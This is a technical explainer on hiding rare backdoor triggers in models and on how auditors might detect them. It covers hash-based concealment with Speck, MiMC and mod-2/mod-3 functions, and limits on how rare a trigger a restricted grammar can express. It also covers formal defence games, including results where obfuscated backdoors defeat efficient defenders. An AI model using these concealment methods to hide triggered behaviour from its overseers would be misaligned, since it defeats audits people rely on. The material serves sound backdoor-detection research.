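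### One round of Speck

Many ciphers use just these three operations. One of the simplest is Speck, which Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues (2013) designed at the US National Security Agency for small devices. Its smallest version holds 32 digits in two 16-digit words, x and y, and repeats the following round 22 times, with a different key word k each time:

x ← (rotr(x, 7) + y) ⊕ k
y ← rotl(y, 2) ⊕ x

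Here rotr rotates to the right, and the addition keeps only the last 16 bits. Each round has five operations (two rotations, one addition and two exclusive-ors), so the 22 rounds take 110 operations. The key schedule reuses the same round to compute the key words from a master key, which takes another 105. The version for two 32-bit words, which fits the a and b of the running example, rotates by 8 and 3 places and has 26 or 27 rounds.

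A one-digit change is easy to trace when every key word is zero, because the all-zero input then stays at zero in every round. If a second input has a single 1, every later 1 in its run marks a digit on which the two runs differ.

| Rounds | x | y | Digits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000000000000001 | 0000000000000000 | 1 |
| 1 | 0000001000000000 | 0000001000000000 | 2 |
| 2 | 0000001000000100 | 0000101000000100 | 5 |
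| 3 | 0001001000001000 | 0011101000011000 | 9 |
| 4 | 0100101000111100 | 1010001001011100 | 14 |
| 5 | 0001101011110000 | 1001001110000010 | 13 |
| 6 | 0111001110110111 | 0011110110111101 | 22 |
| 7 | 1010110010100100 | 0101101001010000 | 13 |
| 8 | 1010001110101001 | 1100101011101000 | 16 |

The third round is the first with a carry. Rotating x right by 7 gives 0000100000000100. Adding y, which is 0000101000000100, produces two carries and gives 0001001000001000, the new x. Rotating y left by 2 gives 0010100000010000, and taking the exclusive-or of that with the new x gives 0011101000011000.

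Two unrelated 32-bit numbers differ in about 16 bits, and the two runs differ by nearly that many after four rounds. Xu and Ming, in *Cryptographic Function Detection in Obfuscated Binaries via Bit-precise Symbolic Loop Mapping*, define this avalanche effect as a slight change in the input causing significant changes in the output.

### From a cipher to a hash

Thorough mixing alone doesn't hide anything, because someone who holds the key must be able to decrypt. Beaulieu and colleagues give the inverse of a Speck round, which recovers the old y as rotr(x ⊕ y, 2) and then the old x as rotl((x ⊕ k) − old y, 7). In a symbolic model, the key words are constants that anyone can read. If the trigger condition is [E(a, b) = c], where E is all the rounds of Speck, an auditor can start from c and run the rounds backwards to find the trigger.

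A hash function has to be easy to compute and hard to run backwards. One standard way to make one from a cipher is to combine the result with the original input:

h(a, b) = E(a, b) ⊕ (a, b)

To undo the last step, the auditor would need to know a and b, the numbers the auditor is looking for. Speck is only an illustration here. Beaulieu and colleagues write that they made no effort to resist attackers who know the key and did not evaluate their ciphers for use as hashes. A careful writer would choose a function designed for hashing, such as BLAKE3, which Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, describes as essentially a long sequence of exclusive-ors, additions and rotations.

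### A hash that ends in zeros

Suppose that h produces outputs of at least k binary digits that look random. The model

3a + 5b + 1000·[h(a, b) mod 2^k = 0]

departs from the ordinary rule when the last k digits of the hash are all zero. Each digit is zero for about half of all inputs, so the density is about 2^-k. The program for h has the same length for every k, and naming k takes only about log₂(k) bits. Doubling k therefore squares the density at a cost of one bit.

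| k | Trigger density | Bits to name k | Bits for a randomly chosen trigger of this density | Expected number of trigger pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^-16 | 4 | 16 | 2^48 |
| 32 | 2^-32 | 5 | 32 | 2^32 |
| 64 | 2^-64 | 6 | 64 | 1 |
| 128 | 2^-128 | 7 | 128 | 2^-64 |

The counting argument still holds because the writer hasn't chosen where the triggers fall. The same was true of the gcd formula at the start, but number theory fixed the density of its triggers, whereas here the writer can adjust the density by changing k.

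The formula is short, but nobody, including its writer, can tell from it where the triggers are. If h behaves like a random function, finding a trigger takes about 2^k tries for the writer and the auditor alike. At ten million evaluations a second, that is about seven minutes for k = 32 and about 58,000 years for k = 64. With k = 64, there is also a 37% chance that no pair of 32-bit numbers sets off the trigger, and with k = 128 the extra term is almost certainly zero everywhere.

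To make a particular input a trigger, a writer can put an adjustable constant t inside h and try values until that input's hash ends in k zeros. The search takes about 2^k tries and the resulting t has about k digits, so the hash saves no length when the writer chooses the location.

### Comparing with a stored hash

The writer can avoid that search by picking the trigger first. Suppose the writer chooses a = 2718281828 and b = 3141592653, computes their hash once, and writes the result into the model as c:

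3a + 5b + 1000·[h(a, b) = c]

With a 64-bit hash the density is again about 2^-64. The constant c takes about 64 bits, as it must for a randomly chosen pair. But neither ten-digit number appears in the formula, and a reader who understands every operation still can't see which input matters. Websites similarly store a hash of each password, so that a thief who copies the file can't simply read the passwords.

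The writer evaluated h once, but an auditor who knows no better method has to try inputs one by one, even though c completely determines the possible answers.

Hiding a trigger this way also requires more possible inputs than an auditor can try. If the model hashed only `a`, an auditor could try all 4.3 billion values in about seven minutes. Even with a much wider input, an auditor could quickly find a guessable trigger, such as a name or a date, by hashing a list of likely candidates.

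Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how to plant a backdoor in any classifier. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test limited to querying the original and backdoored versions can find an input on which they differ.

### Hardness is an assumption

Nobody has proved that BLAKE3, or any other hash function, is hard to invert. Cryptographers trust a design because capable people have attacked it for years and failed, and they track progress by attacking versions with fewer rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) lists the largest number of rounds broken by a published attack that is faster than brute force but still too slow to run. This is 14 of 22 rounds for the 32-bit version of Speck, and, among widely used ciphers, 7 of 20 for ChaCha and 7 of 10 for AES. The attack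 on Speck takes about 2^60.6 steps.

These numbers are only indirect evidence about triggers, because the attacks are designed to recover a secret key, whereas in a symbolic model the key is visible and the input is unknown. Some of the theory also depends on the key being secret. *Towards non-independence of modular additions in searching differential trails of ARX ciphers* (2022) explains that a key word enters Speck between consecutive additions, so analysts can treat the input of the second addition as random. This assumption is an approximation when the key words are fixed and known.

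AI systems have recently made such attacks easier to find. Fluri and colleagues gave five language models 142 designs for which the researchers had found no published practical attack. Each model broke 6 to 12 of them at full strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that one of the company's models found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, another cipher built from additions, rotations and exclusive-ors. The attack runs in under an hour and needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages, while the best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs. The same model improved attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon by less than a factor of ten.

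Aumasson, who helped design BLAKE3, doesn't expect language models to break the established ciphers and hashes. His main reason is that exclusive-or and addition each destroy linearity with respect to the other, so mixing them over many rounds leaves no larger structure to reason about. The results so far fit his view, since most of the full-strength designs that were broken had received little study. But an argument from the absence of known structure can fail without warning. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. A hash that a writer invents for one model deserves much less trust than any of these, so an auditor may be able to break it.

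### Mixing without bitwise operations

Removing exclusive-or, "and", shift and rotate from the grammar doesn't help if floor and remainder stay, because the writer can rebuild all four. Floor and remainder can extract a number's binary digits. Adding two digits and taking the remainder modulo 2 gives their exclusive-or, and multiplying them gives "and". Removing addition instead doesn't help either, because Simon, a cipher introduced in the same paper as Speck, uses only rotation, exclusive-or and "and".

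#### Cubing modulo a prime

Some hash-like functions need no digits at all. Albrecht, Grassi and colleagues (2016), in *MiMC*, describe a cipher whose round adds the key and a constant and then cubes the result. They intended it for cryptographic protocols in which multiplications are expensive and additions almost free. With the key set to zero, and working modulo a prime p, the round is

x → (x + c)³ mod p

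The prime p must be one where 3 and p − 1 share no factor, because otherwise different inputs can have the same cube modulo p. For p = 7, the cubes of 1, 2 and 4 are all 1. For p = 11, the cubes of 0 to 10 are 0, 1, 8, 5, 9, 4, 7, 2, 6, 3 and 10, so every number appears once.

With p = 11 and three rounds using the constants 0, 5 and 2, the input 4 becomes 9, then 5, then 2. The neighbouring input 5 becomes 4, then 3, then 4. As with Speck, someone who knows the constants can reverse the rounds. Modulo 11, the cube root of a number is its seventh power. Starting from the output 2, the seventh power is 7, and subtracting 2 gives 5. The seventh power of 5 is 3, and subtracting 5 gives 9. The seventh power of 9 is 4, the original input.

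To make a hash, Albrecht and colleagues use a larger version of the function inside a sponge construction. The sponge keeps a state of 1,025 bits, mixes the message into 512 of those bits one block at a time, and applies all the rounds after each block. The other 513 bits never appear in the output, so someone who has only the hash doesn't know the full state needed to run the function backwards.

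The number of rounds is chosen to prevent a specific attack. Each round multiplies the degree by three, so r rounds give a polynomial of degree 3^r in x. An attacker with one more input–output pair than the degree can reconstruct the polynomial, just as two points determine a straight line. Three rounds give degree 27, so 28 pairs are enough. For 129-bit numbers the cipher has 82 rounds, because 3^82 is greater than 2^129 and the attacker would need more pairs than exist. The same attack broke an earlier cipher based on cubing, which had only six rounds. Albrecht and colleagues mention that a standard textbook had dismissed such constructions as "not serious, for various reasons".

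The large prime modulus matters because it lets every bit of the result depend on every bit of the input. When arithmetic instead wraps around at 2^32, the last k bits of a sum or product depend only on the last k bits of the inputs, so an auditor can solve a condition on those bits from right to left.

Aumasson excludes algebraic hash functions of this kind from his argument because they have a clean mathematical description that an attacker might exploit. Using one in a symbolic model requires a stronger assumption than using BLAKE3.

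#### Sums modulo 2 and modulo 3

Boneh, Ishai and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Crypto Dark Matter*, proposed a function that needs only addition and remainders modulo 2 and 3. It takes binary digits as input and computes many sums modulo 2, each over its own secret selection of the digits. It then adds up the results, each 0 or 1, and takes the remainder modulo 3.

With three inputs, suppose the inner sums are x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃, all modulo 2. For the input (1, 0, 1), the sums are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 2. For (1, 1, 0), the sums are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is 1.

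Elimination can solve a system of sums modulo 2 and also a system of sums modulo 3. It fails on the combination, because a simple sum in one system is complicated in the other. Written modulo 3, the sum of n binary digits modulo 2 is

(1 + x₁)·(1 + x₂)·…·(1 + x_n) − 1

Each factor is 1 if its digit is 0 and 2 if its digit is 1, and 2 is the same as −1 modulo 3. So the product is 1 modulo 3 if the number of 1s is even and −1 if it is odd. For 100 digits, multiplying out the brackets gives 2^100 − 1 terms.

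A single output is 0 about a third of the time, so a rare trigger needs several outputs. A model that used twenty and fired only when all of them were 0 would fire on about 3^-20 of inputs, or one in 3.5 billion. But Boneh and colleagues designed their candidate for secret selections and a single output, so a version with public selections and twenty outputs rests on a further assumption. The description is also long. With 256 inputs and 256 inner sums, recording which inputs enter which sum takes 65,536 bits, unless the writer generates the selections by a simple rule.

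### Why reuse matters

All these functions use each intermediate result more than once. A program can do this without recomputing the result. Xu and Ming print TEA, another cipher made of shifts, additions and exclusive-ors, as a C function of about a dozen lines. Its loop contains 17 operations and runs 32 times, for a total of 544 operations.

An expression tree repeats a subexpression everywhere it is used. In each round of Speck, the new y uses the old y and the new x, which already contains the old x and y. The number of input copies in x and y therefore grows from 2 and 3 to 5 and 8, then to 13 and 21, which are Fibonacci numbers. After 22 rounds, the trees for the two outputs contain 2,971,215,073 copies of the inputs in total, while the program uses 110 operations.

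A tree built from addition and multiplication needs at least as many leaves as the degree of the polynomial it computes, as with the polynomials for listable sets. This is because adding two formulas gives at most the larger of their degrees, and multiplying them gives at most the sum. A program that squares its stored result k times reaches degree 2^k. After 80 rounds, the MiMC polynomial has degree 3^80, so a tree for it needs at least 3^80 leaves, or about 1.5 × 10^38.

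A grammar limited to expression trees might therefore seem to exclude hash-like functions. But the limit depends on the list of primitives. If the grammar has a power operator, the round (x + c)³ mod p contains x only once, and the whole of MiMC becomes a single chain:

((((a³ mod p) + c₁)³ mod p) + c₂)³ mod p …

Each further round adds six nodes, so 82 rounds take about 490. Nearly all of the description length, over 20,000 bits, is in the constants and the repeated prime. To keep hashes out of expression trees, a designer also has to remove or restrict powers, including one-input operators such as "square" and "cube".

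### Sensitivity and rarity

Repeating the rule x → 4x(1 − x) k times gives a polynomial of degree 2^k, because each repetition doubles the degree. Each step uses its input twice, so a tree for twenty repetitions contains over a million copies of x, while a program needs only one line in a loop. The rule also equals 1 − (2x − 1)², which contains x only once, so a squaring operator again reduces the tree to a chain.

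The result is extremely sensitive to the input. Twenty repetitions give about 0.942 when starting from 0.3, but about 0.033 when starting from 0.300001. This sensitivity comes from the repeated doubling behind Boué's formula. If x is sin²(t), then 4x(1 − x) is sin²(2t), so each step doubles the difference between the angles for the two starting values, and twenty steps multiply it by about a million.

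However, sensitivity doesn't make a trigger rare. Suppose a model fires when the final value is above 0.999999, and the inputs are uniformly random between 0 and 1. With no repetitions, the density is one in a million. One repetition raises it to one in a thousand, because the rule is flat near its peak at x = 1/2. With more repetitions, it settles at about 0.64 in a thousand. Each extra step doubles the number of intervals on which the model fires but makes them narrower on average, so their total width stays almost the same. After twenty steps there are 524,288 intervals scattered across the whole range, and a few thousand random tests will almost certainly hit one.

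The rarity comes entirely from the threshold. Similarly, changing one digit of a changes about half the digits of h(a, b), but the density of [h(a, b) mod 2^k = 0] depends only on k. In the model built on that condition, increasing a by 1 almost always increases the output by exactly 3, so the model isn't sensitive on ordinary inputs.

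## How rare a behaviour a restricted grammar can express

The triggers so far have relied on operations that can single out a few inputs, such as equality tests, remainders, rounding and hashes. A grammar without these operations limits how rare a trigger can be. We can find the limit by subtracting the ordinary rule from the model. The difference is zero wherever the two agree, so the trigger density is the share of inputs where it isn't zero. If the model and the rule are both polynomials of degree at most d, so is their difference, and any general fact about such polynomials applies to it.

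### Polynomials

A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d zeros. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables. If a tester picks each input independently and uniformly from a set of N numbers, a nonzero polynomial of total degree d (the largest sum of exponents in any term) is zero with probability at most d/N. For degree 1,000 and 32-bit inputs, this is about 2.3 × 10^-7. So if a polynomial model differs from its rule on any input, it differs on almost all of them, and a single random test is nearly certain to expose the difference if the tester compares the outputs exactly.

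The proof for two inputs shows why the number of inputs doesn't matter. The difference is a polynomial in b whose coefficients are polynomials in a. If the highest power of b is b^k, its coefficient has degree at most d − k, so it is zero for at most a share (d − k)/N of the values of a. For every other a, the difference is a polynomial of degree k in b, which is zero for at most a share k/N of the values of b. The two shares add up to d/N, so the difference is zero for at most that share of the pairs (a, b).

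The limit depends on the degree, and a program that reuses intermediate results can reach a high degree in a few steps. The lemma also holds for arithmetic modulo a prime p. In that arithmetic, the polynomial 1 − (a − c)^(p−1) equals 1 when a = c and 0 otherwise, by Fermat's little theorem. With p = 4294967311, the first prime above 2^32, this equality test takes only 35 multiplications. If arithmetic wraps around at 2^32, the lemma fails even at low degree. For example, 2^31·a has degree 1 but is zero for every even a.

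#### Large departures on an interval

An auditor working with rounded real numbers may see only large departures. Andrey Markov proved in the 1890s that if a polynomial of degree d stays between −M and M on the interval from −1 to 1, its slope there is at most d²M. If the difference between two formulas is such a polynomial, with peak size M, it can fall from its peak to M/2 only over a distance of at least 1/(2d²). The interval extends at least that far on one side of the peak. Since the interval has length 2, the difference is at least half its peak size on at least 1/(4d²) of the interval.

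The polynomial x^1024, which a program can compute with ten squarings, is nearly flat in the middle of the interval from −1 to 1 and rises to 1 at both ends. It exceeds 1/2 only where the absolute value of x is above 0.99932, which is one part in 1,478 of the interval. Markov's limit for this degree is one part in 4,194,304, so x^1024 exceeds 1/2 on about 2,800 times as much of the interval as the limit requires.

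The Remez inequality limits how far a polynomial can rise on one part of an interval if it stays small on the rest. *The geometric Kannan-Lovasz-Simonovits lemma* describes the polynomial with the rarest peak, a stretched Chebyshev polynomial that oscillates within narrow bounds over most of the interval and rises sharply at one end. The inequality implies that a polynomial of degree d must exceed half its peak on at least about 0.43/d² of the interval, so the estimate from Markov's inequality is within a factor of two of the best possible.

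The same inequality guarantees a much larger share of the interval when the threshold for a departure is lower. A polynomial of degree 10 may exceed half its peak on only 0.43% of the interval, but it exceeds a millionth of its peak on at least 38%. An auditor who can detect such small departures by comparing outputs to many digits therefore needs very few tests.

#### More inputs

The limits for large departures weaken quickly as the number of inputs grows. For example, the degree-two polynomial 1 − (x₁² + … + x_n²) on the n-dimensional unit ball peaks at the centre. It exceeds half its peak only within 1/√2 of the centre, a region that fills 2^(−n/2) of the ball. With 64 inputs, this share is 2^-32, the same as the fraction of 32-bit numbers that pass an equality test against a fixed value. *The geometric Kannan-Lovasz-Simonovits lemma* uses this polynomial to show that no bound of this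 kind can be independent of the number of inputs. Smaller departures are still common, since with 64 inputs the polynomial exceeds 2% of its peak on half the ball.

Yuri Brudnyi and Michael Ganzburg found the sharp limit for polynomials with several inputs, as *Norming Sets and Related Remez-type Inequalities* (2013) reports. The smallest share of a convex region on which a polynomial of degree d with n inputs can exceed half its peak is roughly (0.43/d²)^n. At degree 10, that is one part in 231 for one input and about 1.5 × 10^-12 for five.

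#### Polynomials on bits

If every input is 0 or 1, then x² equals x, so no variable needs to appear more than once in a term. After this simplification, a nonzero polynomial of degree d is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^-d of the inputs, however many bits there are. To see why, take a term of the highest degree, say x₁x₂…x_d, and fix all the other bits in any way. This term cannot cancel, because any other term that became a multiple of x₁x₂…x_d would have had degree higher than d. That leaves a nonzero polynomial in the d free bits, which is nonzero for at least one of their 2^d settings.

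The chain of 32 yes-or-no conditions that tests for a single 32-bit number reaches this limit exactly. As a polynomial, it is a product of 32 factors, each either x or 1 − x, with density 2^-32. Limiting the degree to 10 guarantees that any departure affects at least one input in 1,024.

### Smooth functions

Suppose that neither the model nor the ordinary rule changes by more than L times the distance between any two inputs, where distance means the largest change in any one coordinate. Their difference then changes by at most 2L times the distance, so if it is Δ at some point, it is at least Δ/2 everywhere within a distance of Δ/(4L). When each of the n coordinates runs from 0 to 1, this neighbourhood fills at least (Δ/(4L))^n of the unit cube. The fraction is smallest when the trigger is in a corner, because most of the neighbourhood then falls outside the cube.

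With one input, L = 10 and Δ = 1, the share is at least 1/40, and 28 random tests have an even chance of finding the departure. Each further input divides the guaranteed share by 40, so it is about 2^-32 with six inputs and about 10^-32 with twenty. If L instead limits the change per unit of straight-line distance, the guaranteed share for twenty inputs falls to about 2 × 10^-40.

A limit on slope also helps little in the running example. The rule 3a + 5b changes by at most 8 when a and b each change by at most 1, so a designer might set the limit L to 10. A departure of 1000 must then stay above 500 over a block of at least 26 values of a by 26 values of b. This raises the minimum density only from 2^-64 to about 2^-54.6, because 26 is a tiny fraction of the 2^32 values a 32-bit number can take.

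Smoothness without a limit on slope gives no guarantee, because a smooth function can be zero on any closed set and nonzero everywhere else. *Remez-Type Inequality for Smooth Functions* (2013) notes this and restores a version of the Remez inequality by adding a term that depends on the size of the function's derivatives.

### Decision trees

A decision tree that tests one bit at each step is also a polynomial on bits. The polynomial is a sum over the leaves, in which each leaf contributes its output multiplied by x for every bit that its path requires to be 1 and by 1 − x for every bit that its path requires to be 0. A tree of depth k gives a polynomial of degree at most k. Therefore, if two trees of depth at most k differ on any input, they differ on at least a 2^-k fraction of the inputs.

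Limiting a tree's number of leaves is a much weaker restriction than limiting its depth. A tree with 33 leaves can be a single chain of depth 32, which is enough to isolate one 32-bit number.

A depth limit restricts how rare a behaviour a decision tree can express only if the tree's tests divide the inputs fairly evenly. Many decision trees compare whole numbers with thresholds, which can divide the inputs very unevenly. Such a tree can check whether a is above 2718281827 and then whether it is above 2718281828, which isolates the single value 2718281828 at depth two.

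| Restriction | Departure counted | Minimum share of inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree d, inputs from a set of N numbers | any | 1 − d/N | 0.9999998 for d = 1000, 32-bit inputs |
| Degree d, one real input | above half the peak | about 0.43/d² | 1 in 231 for d = 10 |
| Degree d, n real inputs | above half the peak | about (0.43/d²)^n | 1.5 × 10^-12 for d = 10, n = 5 |
| Degree d on bits | any | 2^-d | 1 in 1,024 for d = 10 |
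| Tree of depth k on bits | any | 2^-k | 1 in 1,024 for k = 10 |
| Slope at most L, n real inputs | at least half of Δ | (Δ/4L)^n | 1/40 for n = 1, 10^-32 for n = 20 (L = 10, Δ = 1) |

### Judging one input at a time

When a language allows triggers too rare for sampling, a defender can still examine each input as it arrives. Christiano and colleagues presented a formal game for this kind of defence at ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, in 2025. All functions in the game output 0 or 1 and belong to a family that both sides know. ARC suggests reading a larger output one bit at a time. The game has four steps:

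1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function f from the family.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a second function f* from the family. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender can read the whole function and must accept or reject.

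The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f*, so guessing wins half the time.

The family of equality tests shows why the order of the steps matters. Suppose the attacker chooses f = [a = 5] and the trigger is then 2718281828. The only function in the family that differs from f on that input is [a = 2718281828], which returns 1 there. Since f returns 0 on almost every random input, the defender can reject whenever the output is 1. But if the attacker knew x* before choosing f, they could in effect remove a trigger instead of inserting one, by choosing f = [a = x*] and any other equality test as f*. The output would then be 0 in both cases, apart from a tiny chance, and the defender could do no better than guess.

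#### The VC-dimension theorem

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the VC dimension of the family almost completely determines who wins. For a family of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless these bounds fall below one half. With d = 100 and ε = one in a million, the probability is between 99.85% and 99.995%.

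In the winning method, the defender learns a replacement for the function without trusting its output on the suspicious input. With ε at one in a million, the defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, runs the given function on them, and uses the results to predict the output for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function's output. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably misses the attacker's changes. A sample of 200,000 has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input on which f and f* differ, so in most rounds the defender learns only the ordinary behaviour.

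The upper limit comes from a set of d inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The attacker can flip the trigger's label without changing the other labels in the set and still have a function from the family, and the defender has no reason to think either version more likely.

The theorem and the counting argument together give a guarantee that holds for every list of primitives. Fewer than 2^(L+1) models have descriptions of at most L bits, and labelling d inputs in every way takes 2^d different models, so the VC dimension of the whole family is at most L. If models are at most 10,000 bits long, which is enough for a simple hash, and the changes affect at most a 2^-32 fraction of inputs, the defender wins more than 99.99% of the time. Formulas of a fixed shape whose sine arguments stay bounded also have a finite VC dimension, so the theorem covers them even when their constants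 are very long.

The prediction method takes exponential time, so this result is about how much information the defender has and doesn't provide a practical tool.

#### Defenders with limited time

Any family that an efficient algorithm can learn also has an efficient defence if ε is small enough, because the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions. In a model of computation where programs can query a random function, some families have an efficient defence even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a family of 2^n random functions on n-bit inputs. Any two of these functions differ on about half the inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose and the defender can always accept.

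For general circuits, which can reuse intermediate results as programs do, the attacker wins under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and produces outputs that no efficient test can distinguish from random. It also uses an indistinguishability obfuscator, which rewrites circuits so that no efficient test can determine which of two identically behaving circuits a rewritten version came from.

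The function f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. To build f*, the attacker replaces f's key with a "punctured" key, which works on every input except x* and reveals nothing about the correct output there. The attacker then stores the opposite of the correct output for x* and obfuscates the result.

A third circuit, which uses the punctured key but stores the correct output, shows why the defender can't detect the change. It behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscator hides which of the two the defender has. It differs from f* in only one stored bit, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which value of that bit is right. An efficient defender who holds the complete circuit and the trigger, the only one of the 2^n inputs on which f and f* differ, therefore wins barely more than half the time. A defender who also had the original key could compute the correct output and notice the change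 at once.

#### A fast defence for decision trees

Decision trees on uniformly random bits have a defence that takes no longer than running the tree. The defender counts the different bits that the tree tests on its way to a leaf (the depth). For a tree with at most s leaves and a permitted failure rate δ, the defender rejects if 2^-depth is at most δ/s. With 1,000 leaves and a failure rate of 1%, the defender rejects at depth 17 or more.

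False alarms are uncommon because each leaf at depth 17 or more receives at most one random input in 100,000, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so together they receive at most 1% of random inputs. The trigger is also random, and the attacker chose f before seeing it, so in f it almost always reaches a leaf of depth 16 or less. In f* it reaches a new leaf, and the two functions differ on every input that reaches both leaves. The two leaves together test at most as many bits as the sum of their depths, so if f and f* differ on less than one input in ten billion, the depths must add up to at least 34. The new leaf therefore has depth at least 18, and the defender rejects.

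The defender in this case looks at how the model reaches its answer and never runs it on another input. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic. They leave open whether efficient defences exist for Boolean formulas, which combine bits using "and", "or" and "not" without reusing results. One natural idea is to flag inputs that produce an unusual combination of values at some gate, meaning a single operation in the formula. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats it. With four bits, writing "and" as multiplication and "or" as ∨, the formula is

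((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)·x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)·x₃

Multiplying out the formula gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄, which differs from the ordinary rule, x₃x₄, only on the input 1110. The same pattern with 32 bits has 181 nodes and a trigger density of 2^-32. On random inputs, every gate receives each combination of its two input values at least one-eighth of the time, so no single gate does anything unusual on the trigger. Multiplying out exposes the long product, which suggests that a defender should rewrite a formula before watching its gates.

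#### What a flag covers

The check covers only the input being tested. It doesn't certify the model, and accepting a million inputs doesn't show that the next one is safe. The defender has to run the check every time the model is used, and in the example above, each of the vote's many rounds takes hundreds of thousands of evaluations.

The win probability also depends on a coin toss in which the trigger is sent half the time, whereas in practice almost every input is ordinary. In the example with VC dimension 100, the proof allows the defender to reject up to 0.1% of ordinary inputs, or 1,000 false alarms in every million. A user can tolerate that if a rejection only sends the input to a slower check, but not if it shuts the system down.

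Certifying a whole model is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues used digital signatures to build a backdoored model that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one, even with access to all its parameters. ARC notes that the defence Goldwasser and colleagues propose against it works at run time, by averaging the model's output over random changes to the input, and requires the model to be reasonably smooth.

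### Which circuits an algorithm can learn

Efficient learning gives an efficient defence, so results about learning help show which languages a defender can handle. The standard definition of learning is Leslie Valiant's probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives random inputs labelled with the correct outputs and must, with high probability, produce a model that is wrong on only a small share of inputs. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys what algorithms can learn in this sense.

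A single threshold gate outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough. A polynomial-time algorithm can learn such gates under any input distribution, because each labelled example is one linear inequality in the unknown weights. Such a gate can still be a very rare trigger. One that outputs 1 only when 32 input bits sum to 32 has density 2^-32.

Constant-depth logic consists of "and", "or" and "not" gates in a fixed number of layers, with any number of inputs to each gate. In 1989, Linial, Mansour and Nisan found an algorithm that learns such logic from its outputs on uniformly random inputs. For n input bits, it runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n raised to a power of log n. For n = 64, n^(log₂ n) is about 69 billion, compared with 1.8 × 10^19 for 2^n. The algorithm estimates how strongly the output correlates with the exclusive-or of each small group of input bits and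 combines these estimates into a low-degree polynomial. It works because such a polynomial approximates constant-depth logic well on average. Kharitonov showed that this running time is close to the best possible if factoring is sufficiently hard.

Recent work extends the result to some inputs whose bits depend on one another. *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a quasi-polynomial-time learning algorithm for networks of interacting variables, provided a fast procedure can sample any one variable by looking at only a small part of the network. An earlier 2026 result also required the number of variables near any given one to grow slowly with distance. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) reports a widespread belief that, under arbitrary distributions, learning is intractable for many families.

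Adding gates that compute remainders modulo one fixed prime makes learning harder. In 2016 Carmosino and colleagues gave a quasi-polynomial learning algorithm for uniform inputs, but the learner must be able to choose inputs and see their outputs. An auditor who has the model can always do this. However, a learner that chooses its own inputs might choose ones where f and f* differ, so the defence doesn't follow automatically. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) lists learning the same circuits from random examples alone as an open question. The 2016 algorithm also covers only one prime at a time, whereas the hash-like function combines sums modulo 2 and modulo 3.

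Assuming that factoring is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn constant-depth circuits of majority gates, even when inputs are uniformly random and it can query the function. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1, and Naor and Reingold showed that five layers of these gates are enough to compute pseudorandom functions. Such circuits can also multiply and divide long numbers, so a grammar with ordinary arithmetic on numbers of unlimited length can express functions that are hard to learn.

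| Language | Uniform inputs | Any input distribution |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold gate | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision trees with s leaves | n^O(log s), or polynomial time with queries | n^O(log s), or polynomial time with queries |
| Constant-depth logic | quasi-polynomial time | about 2^(n^(1/3)) for two layers, no large improvement on 2^n known for three |
| Constant-depth logic with remainders modulo one prime | quasi-polynomial time with queries | at least as hard as constant-depth logic |
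| Constant-depth majority circuits | no efficient algorithm if factoring is hard | no efficient algorithm if factoring is hard |

These running times are for learners that may output any kind of model. An auditor may want the learned copy in a particular readable form, which can be harder to produce. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any rule that is an "or" of three "and"s if it may return a different kind of formula. Servedio gives a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can always return the rule as an "or" of three "and"s, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

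### Why an accurate copy can lack the trigger

PAC learning permits a small error because, as Servedio explains, ruling out every rare "corner case" might require seeing all possible inputs. A hidden trigger is such a case, so a learner that may be wrong on one input in a thousand can miss a trigger of density 2^-32 and still easily meet the requirement.

Some learning algorithms remove rare rules by design. In a formula that is an "or" of several "and"s, an "and" of t conditions on different bits holds for only 2^-t of uniform inputs, so an algorithm can ignore the long ones and lose very little accuracy. *Testable Testing* (2026) uses the same idea for decision lists, which check one bit after another and stop at the first match. Cutting a list off after log₂(2/ε) checks changes its output on at most ε/2 of uniform inputs. For ε = 1%, eight checks are enough, so a rule that applies only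 after 32 failed checks disappears from the shortened list.

The algorithm for constant-depth logic estimates correlations too imprecisely to detect rare triggers. Changing a function on 2^-32 of inputs changes each correlation by at most 2^-31, or about 5 × 10^-10. With a million examples, the random error in each estimate is about 0.001, roughly two million times larger.

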